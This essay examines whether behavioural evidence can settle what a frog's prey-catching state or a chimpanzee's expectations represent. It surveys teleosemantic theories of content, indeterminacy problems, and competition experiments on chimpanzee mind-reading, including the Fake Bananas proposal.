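# Can behavioural experiments settle what an animal or machine represents?

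## Content, error and the rival descriptions of a frog's snap

A frog catches insects by flicking out its tongue at small moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog may also snap at an air-gun pellet that crosses its field of view. Some state inside the frog, presumably a pattern of brain activity, comes between the sight and the snap. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this state represents a fly, a meal, or merely something small, dark and moving. The question belongs to the theory of mental content, the part of the philosophy of mind that asks what makes a state of a brain or computer about one thing and not another. Psychologists who study animals face the same question whenever they agree on what an animal did but disagree on what it had in mind.

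*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), a study of the frog's optic nerve, reported that the frog chooses its food by size and movement alone. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, so a bit of dangled meat will fool it, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. One group of nerve fibres responded to small dark objects moving against their background. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but they fired strongly when a magnet was used to move a fly-sized object across the photograph.

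The content of a state is what the state is about, and it determines whether the state is correct or in error. A belief that today is sunny, for example, is true only on sunny days. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, which in the frog is the neural activity that triggers the snap. A state misrepresents when it occurs but what it represents is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. The vehicle is a state of Joan's brain, the content is that a cat is present, and the state misrepresents because the animal is a fox. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would not represent anything, which is why so much of the literature on content is about mistakes.

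Not every failure is a misrepresentation in this sense. When a hungry frog fails to snap at a motionless fly, it misses a meal, but the state that triggers snapping never occurs and so cannot be wrong.

### Counting the frog's mistakes

Suppose a frog snaps 100 times in an afternoon, at 80 flies, 12 other edible insects, 5 pellets and 3 drifting crumbs of soil. How many of those snaps were mistakes?

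| If the state represents | it was correct | it was in error | The errors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | 80 times | 20 times | the other insects, the pellets, the soil |
| prey | 92 times | 8 times | the pellets, the soil |
| a fly or a pellet | 85 times | 15 times | the other insects, the soil |
| a small dark moving speck | 100 times | never | – |

The frog did the same hundred things in every row, so watching it for a second afternoon would add data without ruling out any of the four descriptions.

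A state with the content in the last row can still be in error, despite the zero. The philosopher Karen Neander, who thinks that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, can point to frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these frogs will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. A hand is not a small dark speck, so the state is in error even on Neander's account. Such errors are rare on her account, and a sign that something in the frog is malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan thinks that the state represents frog food, which means that even a healthy frog is wrong every time it goes for a pellet.

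Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that Neander finds it odd to say the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, because it is operating exactly as it evolved to. Neander grants that people often misrepresent without any malfunction, but they reach many of their beliefs by learning and inference, and a sound method of inference can still produce a false conclusion. She presumes that the frog, by contrast, is simply wired to react.

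Other proposals also differ. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes everything that helped frogs survive, while Manolo Martínez arrives at something close to "fly". All four writers derive content from the function that a state or mechanism acquired in evolution, and they consider the same animal, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to missing observations of frogs.

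### Three forms of indeterminacy

The indeterminacy problem is that several rival contents fit the same facts, and there is no principled way to choose among them. It has at least three forms, though writers often treat it as a single problem, and a remedy for one form may not solve the others.

The disjunction problem is the problem of deciding whether the frog's state represents "fly" or "fly or pellet". It is most acute for the simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A small fox caused Joan to believe she saw a cat. On this theory, the content of her belief must be "a cat or a small fox", and since a small fox was present, she made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, including the frog's. Whatever the frog snaps at is part of what its state represents, so on this theory misrepresentation is impossible.

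Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks the "fly or pellet" form of the problem should worry theorists of content least. Pellets played no part in the evolution of insect-catching, and anyone who allows arbitrary alternatives could equally propose "a mosquito or a flying pig". Distinguishing natural properties from such arbitrary combinations is a general problem in philosophy, and it seems unfair to demand that a theory of content solve it alone. This is a reasonable reply to "fly or pellet", but it does not apply to "small dark moving speck", which also covers the pellets and is not an arbitrary combination.

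The distance problem is whether the frog's state represents the fly or the light pattern the fly causes. Light reflects off the fly, strikes the retina and excites the optic nerve, which leads to the state that triggers the snap. Each link in this chain reliably accompanies the state, so each is a candidate for what the state represents. If the state represented the light pattern, the frog would make no error when a film of a fly produced the same pattern. Few people would say that human perception likewise represents light patterns. Someone who sees a chair across a room walks over and sits on it, which would be strange if their perceptual state represented a pattern of light. But even if it is obvious that the state represents the chair, a theory of content has to explain why.

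In the description problem, the fly and the food are one object in one place, and the choice is between two descriptions of it. The object is a fly, nutritious, small and dark, and each property played some part in the frog's success. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to make the frog a famous problem, asked his readers to assume that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small dark moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies would then have done the frog exactly as much good as snapping at small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that we cannot use the frog's history to choose between the descriptions, and that if the choice is left to us, the content is no longer a natural fact about the frog.

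The same problem arises with detectors more accurate than the frog's, as Artiga's dragonfly example shows. Dragonflies have a set of neurons that stay silent until a target of the right size, about one or two degrees of the visual field, moves in a particular direction. The neurons then steer the dragonfly towards the target, and it catches its prey in about 95% of cases. If its prey consisted only of mosquitoes, one could still ask whether the neurons represent a mosquito, a nutritious thing or a black thing. Greater accuracy leaves fewer occasions on which a target fits one description but not another, and so, if anything, less evidence for choosing among them.

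One quick solution is to say that the state represents all of these properties at once, much as Agar does for the frog. Artiga objects that giving a definite answer is not enough. Neander remarked that a theory on which every mental state represents "Today is Tuesday" would avoid indeterminacy, but it would be a terrible theory. The content must also match, at least roughly, what scientists find it useful to ascribe when they explain behaviour, and no scientist describes a dragonfly as representing a black, non-poisonous, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

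### Modest and ambitious content

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, follows Neander in distinguishing two directions theorists take when pressed to choose between candidate contents. Modest content, such as "small dark moving speck", stays close to appearances the system can reliably tell apart. Ambitious content, such as "fly", goes beyond what the system can now reliably tell apart and so leaves wide room for error. Buckner gives the example of a bird whose eating movements depend on a state that correlates to differing degrees with "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck". Each of these correlates with reward to some extent, and those correlations are all the bird has to learn from if it learns from reward alone.

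If the frog's state means "speck", it was true all hundred times in the invented afternoon, but only 92 of those occurrences led to food. If it means "prey", it was true only 92 times, but every one of them led to food. Bergman credits Martínez with the general point that modest content maximises the chance that the state is true when it occurs, while ambitious content maximises what a true occurrence is worth to the animal. The figures don't show which content the frog's state has.

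Most people favour ambitious contents for human concepts. Buckner's concept of an apple is still a concept of apples even if he sometimes applies it to wax fruit or a roundish pear. If it had the modest content "apple-looking", applying it to the wax fruit would not be a mistake, because the wax fruit does look like an apple. Buckner grants that modest contents look more promising for the cells in early vision that respond to edges, and for animals that learn as inflexibly as he takes frogs to do, whereas ambitious contents seem to suit creatures that are better able to detect and respond to their own errors. How much frogs can learn is a question for experiment. He also admits that if content can go beyond what an animal can discriminate, many more contents become possible, which makes the indeterminacy worse.

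### Why a wrong prediction does not settle it

Evidence like this would cast doubt on an ordinary scientific claim. If electrons are negatively charged, they attract positively charged particles, so an electron that failed to do so would count against the claim, at least at first. A physicist might suspect that the instruments were faulty, but not that the electron had made a mistake.

Frogs snap at pellets as well as flies, but this does not by itself refute the hypothesis that the frog's state represents flies. The hypothesis implies that the frog will leave pellets alone only if we also assume that its state is correct on that occasion, and a defender of "fly" can give up that assumption and keep the hypothesis. Giving it up is legitimate because an ascription of content is supposed to allow for error. A theory that denied people the concept of an apple as soon as they mistook a wax apple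 for a real one would be useless for describing anybody's mind. Buckner points out that cognitive scientists do not automatically regard an ascription as disconfirmed when it fails to predict behaviour.

The allowance for error has no obvious limit. With enough tolerance, one could maintain that the frog's state represents elephants and that every snap so far has been a mistake. Someone who holds that the state represents a small, dark speck can also avoid refutation. If the frog snaps at something that is not quite small or not quite dark, they can adjust the description to fit. A snap at a pellet therefore doesn't decide between "fly" and "speck", because advocates of "fly" can count it as a mistake and advocates of "speck" can count it as a success. It would help to have a limit on error that does not depend on which content the theorist already prefers.

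The dispute is over whether there is such a limit and whether a behavioural experiment could find it. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, is among the optimists. Critics had argued that one cannot credit a dog with a belief about a squirrel, because the word carries associations that mean nothing to a dog, such as the squirrel's kinship with rats. Allen answers that experimenters could find out which associations to cancel by carefully comparing what dogs and people can tell apart. He adds that they don't need to define content first. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atomic structure, and a strict early definition would have prejudged what they were trying to find out. He expects the same comparative method to work for computers.

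Others doubt that there is a determinate fact about what the frog represents. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* attributes to Daniel Dennett the view that meanings depend on interpretation and that no determinate, mind-independent fact lies behind them. On that view, choosing between "fly" and "speck" is more like adopting a convention, which we should judge by its convenience. Bergman instead holds that the frog's state does represent, but that its content is indeterminate, much as it is indeterminate exactly where a vague word stops applying. His main evidence is that the leading theorists cannot agree even on which answer a successful theory should give about the frog. He thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is correct.

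That argument has some force for the frog, but less for animals that learn more flexibly. Disagreement might also persist because the disputants have been looking at the wrong evidence. A tally of snaps may well be the wrong evidence, since every party can redescribe it to suit its own view. Buckner holds that when rival camps accept all the data and still differ over content, their dispute is not wholly empirical, because they disagree about what should count as evidence. He does not conclude that the choice is a convention. He thinks a theory of content ought to suggest new experiments that could confirm or disconfirm the rival ascriptions. To support the more ambitious ascription, an experiment would have to find something an animal or a machine would do if its state were about flies, but would not do if its state were only about specks.

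## Why past and present behaviour leave the content open

An animal's history includes both its responses and the reason it came to respond that way. Many philosophers have hoped that this reason would determine a single content, which the responses alone could not do. Buckner concentrates on a theory that Fred Dretske published in 1988, which many regard as the most promising attempt of its period. It applies to animals that learn from reward.

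### Dretske's recruited indicators

Dretske starts from how one thing can indicate another. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no law of nature has to connect the ringing with the visitor, though the connection can't be a coincidence. If squirrels began to ring doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, a ringing bell would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication in this sense leaves no room for error, so representation, which can be mistaken, must involve something more.

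For Dretske the extra ingredient is a function, which a state can acquire through learning. A young bird might have a neural state, N, that tends to occur when an insect is in front of it. At first N has no particular effect on the bird's behaviour. But the bird often gets food when it pecks while N is active, and these rewards strengthen the connection between N and pecking until N controls the pecking. Dretske calls this recruitment. Learning recruited N because of something N indicated, so N now has the function of indicating that thing, and that thing is its content. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and N can likewise have the function of indicating prey even when it occurs with no prey present.

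The account also explains how content could make a difference to behaviour. The bird pecked just now because N occurred, and Dretske calls this the triggering cause. N makes the bird peck, rather than flee or do nothing, because of what N indicated while the bird was learning. He calls this the structuring cause.

### How reliable must an indicator be?

Suppose, using invented figures, that N occurred 100 times while the bird was learning. A small dark moving speck was in front of the bird every time, prey 90 times, a fly 80 times and a housefly 60 times. Then P(F|N), the probability that F is present when N occurs, is 1 for a speck, 0.9 for prey, 0.8 for a fly and 0.6 for a housefly. Buckner argues that Dretske never settled how high this probability has to be, and that his theory fails whatever the answer.

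Dretske's earlier work required P(F|N) = 1 for N to indicate F. By that rule, N indicated specks and none of the other three, so the content is "speck". This implies that the bird made no mistakes in 100 attempts, even though it pecked ten times at something it couldn't eat. It also couldn't have made any, because if N had occurred even once without a speck, N would not have indicated specks, and learning could not have recruited it for that. The bird can start making mistakes only after learning ends or after it moves somewhere that N occurs without specks.

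Buckner finds this unrealistic. Animals make mistakes while they are learning, and they may settle for an imperfect sign when a better one would take too much effort. Their surroundings are noisy and sometimes deceptive, so a perfect sign of anything interesting may not exist. Learning also has no clear end. Studies of human experts show that people can go on improving for decades, so we can't assign all the errors to a period after learning.

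Dretske might reply that an indicator has to be perfect only under suitable background conditions. Perhaps the ten inedible specks appeared in poor light. If we set those occasions aside, prey was present on all of the remaining 90. But our reason for setting them aside can't be that the bird was wrong about prey, since that assumes the bird represents prey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone can easily specify the right conditions without circularity.

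The alternative is to accept imperfect indicators. With a threshold of 0.75, N indicated specks, prey and flies. Mistakes during learning are then possible, but their number depends on which content we choose: none for "speck", 10 for "prey" and 20 for "fly". A threshold of 0.85 would exclude "fly", and one of 0.5 would also admit "housefly", with 40 errors. Nothing in the bird's history favours one threshold over another.

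Dropping the threshold doesn't help. Dretske sometimes writes of the state of affairs that a representation indicates most strongly, but here that is the speck again, so the errors no longer count as errors. Under a looser rule, N indicates anything it makes more probable. If a housefly is in front of the bird 5% of the time in general and 60% of the time when N occurs, then N indicates houseflies too, and all four candidates qualify.

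The rewards favour some contents over others, but they do not single out "prey". If the bird got food on exactly the 90 occasions when prey was present, "prey" matches the rewards better than "speck" or "fly". But "edible thing" matches them just as well, and if some of the prey escaped, "prey that does not escape" matches them better. If we always choose the content that best matches the rewards, we end up with "whatever will turn out to be rewarding", which few people would accept as the content of N.

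### The same gain under every description

Teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from function, covers functions that come from evolution as well as from learning, and evolutionary functions also leave the content open. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature that grabs orange round things, most of which are peaches. He proves that its detector adds exactly as much to the creature's fitness whether we describe it as detecting peaches or as detecting orange round things.

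The bird shows why. Suppose that each prey animal is worth 10 units of benefit and each wasted peck costs 1 unit.

| If N represents | Correct occurrences | Errors | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a speck | 100, worth 890 | none | 890 |
| prey | 90, worth 900 | 10, worth –10 | 890 |
| a fly | 80, worth 800 | 20, worth 90 | 890 |
| a housefly | 60, worth 600 | 40, worth 290 | 890 |

Some of the errors in the last two rows are profitable, because the bird can also eat some insects that aren't flies. Changing the description moves pecks, along with their value, from one column to the other. Natural selection and learning from reward both depend on the total the bird gained, which is the same in every row. A thousand more pecks would change that total equally in all four rows.

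In the bird's case, specks and prey occurred separately ten times. But Fodor asks us to assume that specks and flies always occur together in the frog's surroundings, so selection for catching one would be the same process as selection for catching the other.

We are left with the same candidates for what the frog represents even if we look at causes, which may be more specific than correlations. Flies fed the frog because they were nutritious, and their being dark added nothing to the meal. But the frog snapped because they were small, dark and moving, and without a snap there would have been no meal. Bergman, following Neander, describes the frog as tracking specks in order to track flies, and tracking flies in order to track food. A full explanation of the frog's success mentions all three.

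Separating the properties now, for example by rolling pellets past the frog, does not help either, because those who think the frog represents "fly" already count snaps at pellets as errors.

Fodor also had a more radical worry, adapted from Saul Kripke's work on rules, that any finite history fits indefinitely many rules for the future. For example, the frog's state might represent an insect until next Tuesday and a pellet from then on. If nothing excluded such rules, the state would have no content at all. Millikan replies that the rule that fixes content has to help explain why the frog's ancestors succeeded. Bergman finds this convincing, though he later grants that it relies, like Artiga's reply to "fly or pellet", on a prior distinction between natural and arbitrary properties. Excluding the arbitrary rules leaves a limited range of sensible candidates, from "speck" to "food".

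### Four attempts to break the tie

Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, which in the frog aim the tongue and then swallow and digest whatever it catches. She asks what had to be true for those systems to succeed on the occasions when they did. The frog had to catch food, but the food didn't have to be dark, since a pale fly would have been just as good a meal. The state therefore represents frog food. This also gives a sensible answer to the distance problem, because the pattern of light on the retina does not help explain how a captured insect nourishes a frog.

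But food was not the only requirement. The food also had to be free of poison, and no predator could be close enough to eat the frog first. Neander makes this objection using male hoverflies, which chase females. For a chase to have contributed to later generations, the female had to be fertile and survive long enough to lay eggs. So Millikan's theory seems to imply that a male misrepresents a female if she is infertile, or if a bat is about to eat her.

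Millikan answers that a state can represent only what the system producing it has information about, and that the male's eyes pick up nothing about fertility. Martínez disputes this. Suppose 1,000 objects fly past a male, of which 100 are females and 80 of those are fertile. His detector fires at 90% of the females, fertile or not, and at 10% of everything else. It fires 180 times, 72 of them at fertile females. The chance that a passing object is a fertile female is 8% in general and 40% when the detector fires. The detector therefore carries information about fertility, in the ordinary sense that a fertile female is more likely to be present when it fires, even though the male can't tell a fertile female from an infertile one.

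The same calculation would work for a frog and food without poison. Millikan could require, in addition to information, that the frog be able to tell food without poison from poisoned food. That would exclude "food without poison" as the content, but it would also exclude "food", since the frog cannot tell food from pellets.

David Papineau tries to settle what the frog represents by counting only the job that its tongue-catching system does on its own, which he takes to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the job isn't catching non-poisonous flying insects, since no other system in the frog is responsible for avoiding the poisonous ones.

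Neander holds that a state's content depends on what normally causes it, which for the frog is something "small, dark and moving". She also draws on the neuroscience of toads. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus makes her approach attractive. These imaginary creatures have a brain state that makes them climb hills to look at red sunsets. The climb happens to take them away from their predators, which is why the trait spread. If content depends on what made the behaviour useful, the state represents the absence of predators, even though the kimus are responding to a colour and may never have noticed a predator.

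But small dark objects cause the frog's state by producing a pattern of light on the retina, which is also a normal cause of the state, and a closer one. An approach that takes the state to represent a normal cause, rather than food, therefore needs a reason to choose the objects over the pattern. Neander has proposed one, but Bergman reports that several critics think it fails.

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to choose a single property. Being small, being dark and being nutritious kept occurring together in the frog's surroundings because flies breed more flies. He proposes that the state represents the whole cluster of properties that this process maintains, including wings and fly DNA, which we call "fly". Larger processes, up to the ecology of the entire planet, also hold properties together, so he selects the process that brings in the fewest extra properties.

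This works well for a frog that eats only flies. But the frog in the invented afternoon also caught 12 other insects, and real frogs eat worms. No single process of reproduction makes all these prey both mobile and nutritious, so it is unclear which cluster the state would represent. Artiga also objects that the proposal does not exclude the light pattern on the retina from the cluster, since it regularly occurred with the other properties. Artiga adds that some animals presumably represent simple properties such as redness, which may not belong to a cluster of this kind.

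Artiga's own proposal combines Millikan's with Martínez's. He begins with the properties that explain how the systems using the state succeeded, which excludes the light pattern. From these he selects the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. The proposal also works for honeybees, which collect water to cool their nests. Being H2O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools the nest, so the bees represent water. For toads, which he discusses in place of frogs, Artiga concludes that the content is "fly".

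Artiga admits that the result is less tidy when an animal has a varied diet. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and no one kind of insect explains why the others are nutritious. The content is then something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", which he considers close enough to "bug". For a frog that eats many kinds of insect, the content would presumably be a similar list.

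On Artiga's account, the genetics of insect wings helps to determine what a dragonfly represents, which may seem odd. He replies that the property he selects also makes sense of the animal's behaviour. A toad notices moving shadows, captures small objects and digests nutrients, and flies connect these three activities. That is a fair defence of "fly" as a useful description. But the fact that favours "fly" over "speck" is about insects, and someone who prefers "speck" can accept it without changing their mind about what the toad represents.

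### Can a state have several contents?

Bergman doubts that a better tie-breaker exists, because two reasonable demands on content conflict. We want content to make sense of what an animal does, which favours "fly" over "speck" and "non-poisonous fly" over both. We also want it to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours "speck". Millikan and Neander weigh these demands differently, and Bergman sees no neutral way to decide whose weighting is right.

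Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes that the frog's state has several contents, each with its own standard of correctness. A snap at a fly meets all of these standards, while a snap at a pellet meets the one for "speck" but not the one for "insect". Correctness then becomes a matter of degree, depending on how closely the present occasion resembles those on which the frog's ancestors succeeded. Agar instead combines every property into a single content, which has only one standard.

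Bergman once supported his position by comparing the frog's state to vague words, but he has since withdrawn the comparison. The frog's state has a definite list of contents, whereas even the list of acceptable meanings for a word like "tall" has no sharp boundary.

Even if the state has several contents, scientists and philosophers usually name just one. Following the philosopher Frances Egan, Bergman treats that single content as convenient shorthand. "Insect" is more useful for explaining how frogs stay fed, and "speck" for explaining how the visual system works. This seems plausible for frogs, but accepting several contents raises two problems. Bergman has not decided whether the image on the retina must also count as one of the contents, although hardly anyone thinks the frog represents that image. Artiga also warns that whoever accepts indeterminacy in the dragonfly may have to accept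 it for many unconscious states in the human brain, to which cognitive scientists confidently assign definite contents.

It would be even worse if the indeterminacy spread to beliefs. Most people would reject a theory that leaves open whether someone who believes that it is raining has a belief about rain or about a drumming noise. Bergman thinks the indeterminacy does not spread, because beliefs take part in inference, both in how we arrive at them and in how we use them.

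We can come to believe that it is raining from a noise on the roof, a wet umbrella or a phone call. No single sensation normally produces the belief, so there is no obvious modest content for it to have. Dretske argued in 1986 that a list such as "a drumming noise or a wet umbrella or a phone call" cannot be the content either, because an animal able to learn new signs can always add to the list. Bergman illustrates the point with an imaginary frog that learns to hold back when it hears the pop of an air gun. If its state represented specks, the frog would have learned to ignore specks that were really there, which is an odd description of a frog getting better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies, or food, all along. Peter Schulte has pointed out that the state's content might instead change as the frog learns.

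The different uses of a belief rule out other candidates for its content. The frog's state has one main effect, the snap, so we can include in its content everything that helps the snap succeed, even the absence of poison. Believing that it is raining can lead someone to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or leave the garden unwatered. Each plan needs its own further conditions to succeed, but they all require that it is raining, and Bergman identifies the belief's content with this shared condition.

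Bergman calls the argument somewhat impressionistic, and it has at least one gap. Martínez has asked about beliefs that could never have guided successful action, such as the belief that there was food inside the Pinatubo volcano while it was erupting. It seems clear what this belief is about, but it is hard to see how past successes could have given it that content. Bergman admits he overlooked the problem. He expects teleosemantics to solve it but has not yet explained how.

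If he is right about ordinary beliefs, indeterminacy comes in degrees. The more signs an animal can use to reach a state, and the more purposes the state serves, the fewer contents will fit. Frogs have few of either, since by Bergman's account they can learn little about prey beyond getting used to a repeated stimulus. An animal that can reach the same conclusion from several signs, and act on it in several ways, would be a better test of whether behaviour can ever support the more ambitious description.

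## Competition experiments with chimpanzees and the dispute over what they show

Chimpanzees can learn more signs than frogs can and put what they learn to more uses. Since 1978, when the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", psychologists have tried to find out whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, an ability also called mind-reading. Much of their work concerns what looks like the simplest case, representing that another chimpanzee sees something.

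The first systematic results were discouraging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes experiments from 1996 in which Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees choose which of two people to beg from. The chimpanzees avoided a person whose back was turned, but they also begged from people with opaque buckets over their heads. Children aged two to five passed the same tests. Critics replied that begging from a helpful human is an odd task for chimpanzees, which normally compete with group members for food.

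### A contest over two pieces of food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) made pairs of chimpanzees compete for food. A dominant and a subordinate waited in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room containing two pieces of food. Through partly raised doors, each could look into the middle room and see the other looking. The experimenters then opened the doors and recorded which animal took each piece. Dominants took almost everything they could easily see and reach.

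In the most important test, one piece of food lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small opaque barrier, where the dominant could not see it. The subordinate got a small head start, so it had to choose before it could see where the dominant was going. On some trials the dominant's door stayed shut until the subordinate had chosen, so the dominant's posture at the door could not reveal its intentions either.

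Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), who later tried to replicate the study, report in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* that it used ten chimpanzees. Nine of them served as subordinates, in 27 pairs. Each pair had four trials with one piece of food hidden and one visible, two with both visible, and two with both hidden.

Subordinates took significantly more of the hidden pieces than of the visible ones. This preference disappeared when the experimenters replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, considers this control especially important because the chimpanzees had never encountered transparent barriers when competing with one another. The control also counts against the idea that subordinates simply like to eat beside a barrier.

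Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli were not convinced. A subordinate may get the hidden piece merely because the dominant has taken the other one and left, so its expectations have to be judged from its first choice, not from the food it finally obtains. The original experimenters had judged first choice by agreeing, after each trial, on which way the subordinate seemed to be heading. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli instead recorded which piece the animal reached for first, and they checked their scores against video.

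Their seven chimpanzees, tested in 19 pairs, also got more hidden food than visible food. But the subordinate tended to reach first for the hidden piece in only four pairs, for the visible piece in eight, and for neither in seven. In later experiments, even the animals that tended to approach the hidden food first did not distinguish barriers that blocked the dominant's view from barriers that did not.

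The replication used a smaller room than the original and placed the pieces of food closer together, partly because an early draft of the original paper had given the wrong distance. This may matter, since Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found the preference for hidden food again but also found that it depended on the space in which the animals competed. They suggest that the intensity of the competition affects which strategy a subordinate uses. Krachun (2009) notes that the same design produced no evidence that capuchin monkeys recognise what a dominant can see. The chimpanzee result therefore seems real, but it appears only under some conditions.

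A second study by three of the original experimenters avoids some of these difficulties. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) placed a single piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two opaque barriers. The scene at the moment of choice was the same in every condition, but what the dominant had been able to watch beforehand varied. In some trials it saw where the fruit went, in others its door was closed, and in others the experimenters moved the fruit after it had looked.

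Subordinates got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. But as Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli pointed out, a dominant that knows where the fruit is will often get there first. How often the subordinates approached is a better guide. They held back significantly more often when the dominant had watched the hiding than when its door had been closed. They also held back more often when the dominant was informed than when it was misinformed, but that difference was not significant. In another experiment, subordinates took more food when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that had not. But in a third experiment, subordinates showed no consistent preference between two hidden pieces when the dominant had seen only one of them hidden.

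### Seeing or line of gaze

Even if subordinates do prefer food that the dominant cannot see, there are two possible explanations of how they pick it out. The subordinate may represent that the dominant sees one banana and not the other, or it may represent only the dominant's line of gaze, the straight, unobstructed line from an animal's eyes to an object. An opaque barrier interrupts this line and prevents seeing, while a transparent barrier does neither. The two explanations therefore predict the same choice in every condition of the experiment.

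The dominant's line of gaze is a proximal cue, an observable sign that the subordinate can detect directly. It is evidence for the distal content, which is that the dominant sees. Choosing between the two resembles choosing between "speck" and "fly", except that here the distal content is a mental state.

Sceptics including Povinelli, Derek Penn and Jennifer Vonk raise what is known as the logical problem. A subordinate has to infer what the dominant sees from observable signs, such as line of gaze, and it has to know how dominants behave when those signs are present. An animal that knows this can already predict what the dominant will do, so also inferring that the dominant sees the food does not change the prediction. The sceptics conclude that experiments of this kind cannot support mind-reading over a behaviour-reading hypothesis, on which the animal predicts what others will do from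 observable cues alone. Penn and Povinelli grant that following line of gaze through all the control conditions takes considerable intelligence.

The philosopher Robert Lurz turned the problem into a recipe. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014), sets out its three steps:

1. State the mind-reading hypothesis. For example, the subordinate expects the dominant to take a banana because the dominant sees it.
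2. Identify the observable facts from which the subordinate would have to conclude that the dominant sees the banana. In this case, the banana is in the dominant's line of gaze.
3. Replace the mental state with those facts. The subordinate now expects the dominant to take the banana because it is in the dominant's line of gaze.

If the resulting hypothesis is at least as plausible as the original and makes the same predictions, the experiment has not overcome the logical problem. Lurz applied the same method to his fellow sceptics' proposals. Cecilia Heyes, Povinelli and Vonk, and Penn and Povinelli had each proposed an experiment that they thought could reveal mind-reading, and Lurz argued that each also had a behaviour-reading explanation.

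### The Fake Bananas experiment

Lurz thought that illusions could resolve this problem. If a yellow banana appears to be another colour, an animal can have a clear line of gaze to it without seeing it as yellow. He proposed an experiment with two stages of training followed by a test.

In the first stage, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for real bananas, which are yellow, and fake ones, which are orange but otherwise look the same from a distance. The subordinate should learn that the dominant ignores orange bananas and takes yellow ones only when it can see and reach them.

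In the second stage, the subordinate alone becomes familiar with two transparent barriers. One is clear and leaves the colour of things unchanged, while the other is red and makes yellow things behind it look orange. The subordinate learns this from toys and other objects, and never sees a banana behind either barrier.

For the test, the experimenters put a yellow banana on the subordinate's side of the red barrier and an orange one on its side of the clear barrier. The subordinate gets a small head start. It can see that the first banana is yellow, but from the dominant's side both bananas look orange. Lurz predicts that a mind-reading subordinate will go for the yellow banana, because it expects the dominant to see an orange one and leave it alone. A subordinate that relies on line of gaze should expect the dominant to take the yellow banana, because dominants take yellow bananas that are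 in their line of gaze.

Buckner replies that Lurz did not follow his own recipe thoroughly. The direction of the dominant chimpanzee's eyes is only part of the evidence about how a banana looks to it. The colours of the banana and the barrier are also evidence, and they are just as observable. A behaviour-reading hypothesis that includes them predicts the same choice as the mind-reading hypothesis.

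| If the subordinate goes by | it expects the dominant to | so the subordinate will |
|---|---|---|
| how the banana looks to the dominant | ignore the yellow banana behind the red barrier | take it |
| the dominant's line of gaze alone | go for it | leave it |
| line of gaze and the colours of the banana and barrier | ignore it | take it |

In the last row, the subordinate has sorted situations by the behaviour that goes with them. An orange object in the open looks very different from a yellow object behind a red barrier, but the subordinate can learn that animals new to the barriers treat the two alike. It has watched the dominant ignore orange bananas in the open, so it can expect the dominant to ignore a yellow one behind a red barrier, even though it has never seen that situation.

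Buckner illustrates this with a Japanese colleague who was learning to drive in Germany. Late at night in Japan, a flashing red light means stop, and a flashing yellow light means the driver has right of way. The colleague saw a German driver slow down at a flashing yellow light although there was no other traffic. He realised that a flashing yellow light in Germany works like a flashing red one in Japan, and he could then predict that cars on the crossroad would not give way. He needed to know which situations go with which behaviour, but not how the lights looked to anybody.

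Lurz might hope to prevent the subordinate from learning such a grouping. The subordinate could learn it by noticing that it first reacted to yellow toys behind the red barrier as it did to orange toys in the open, but experimenters could remove this opportunity by letting it only watch while they pulled toys behind the barriers. Buckner thinks the subordinate could still learn the grouping from affordances, the opportunities for action that a scene appears to offer. A pencil standing in a glass of water looks bent, so it also looks as if one could touch it where it isn't. Similarly, a yellow toy behind a red barrier appears to offer the same opportunities as an orange toy. No further control could let the animal learn how a barrier changes the look of things without also letting it learn how the barrier changes what the animal seems able to do with them.

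This explanation requires the subordinate to compare situations that have little in common on the surface, and to treat the dominant as an animal that does not yet know what red barriers do. But Lurz's explanation requires both abilities too, so he cannot easily object that they are beyond a chimpanzee.

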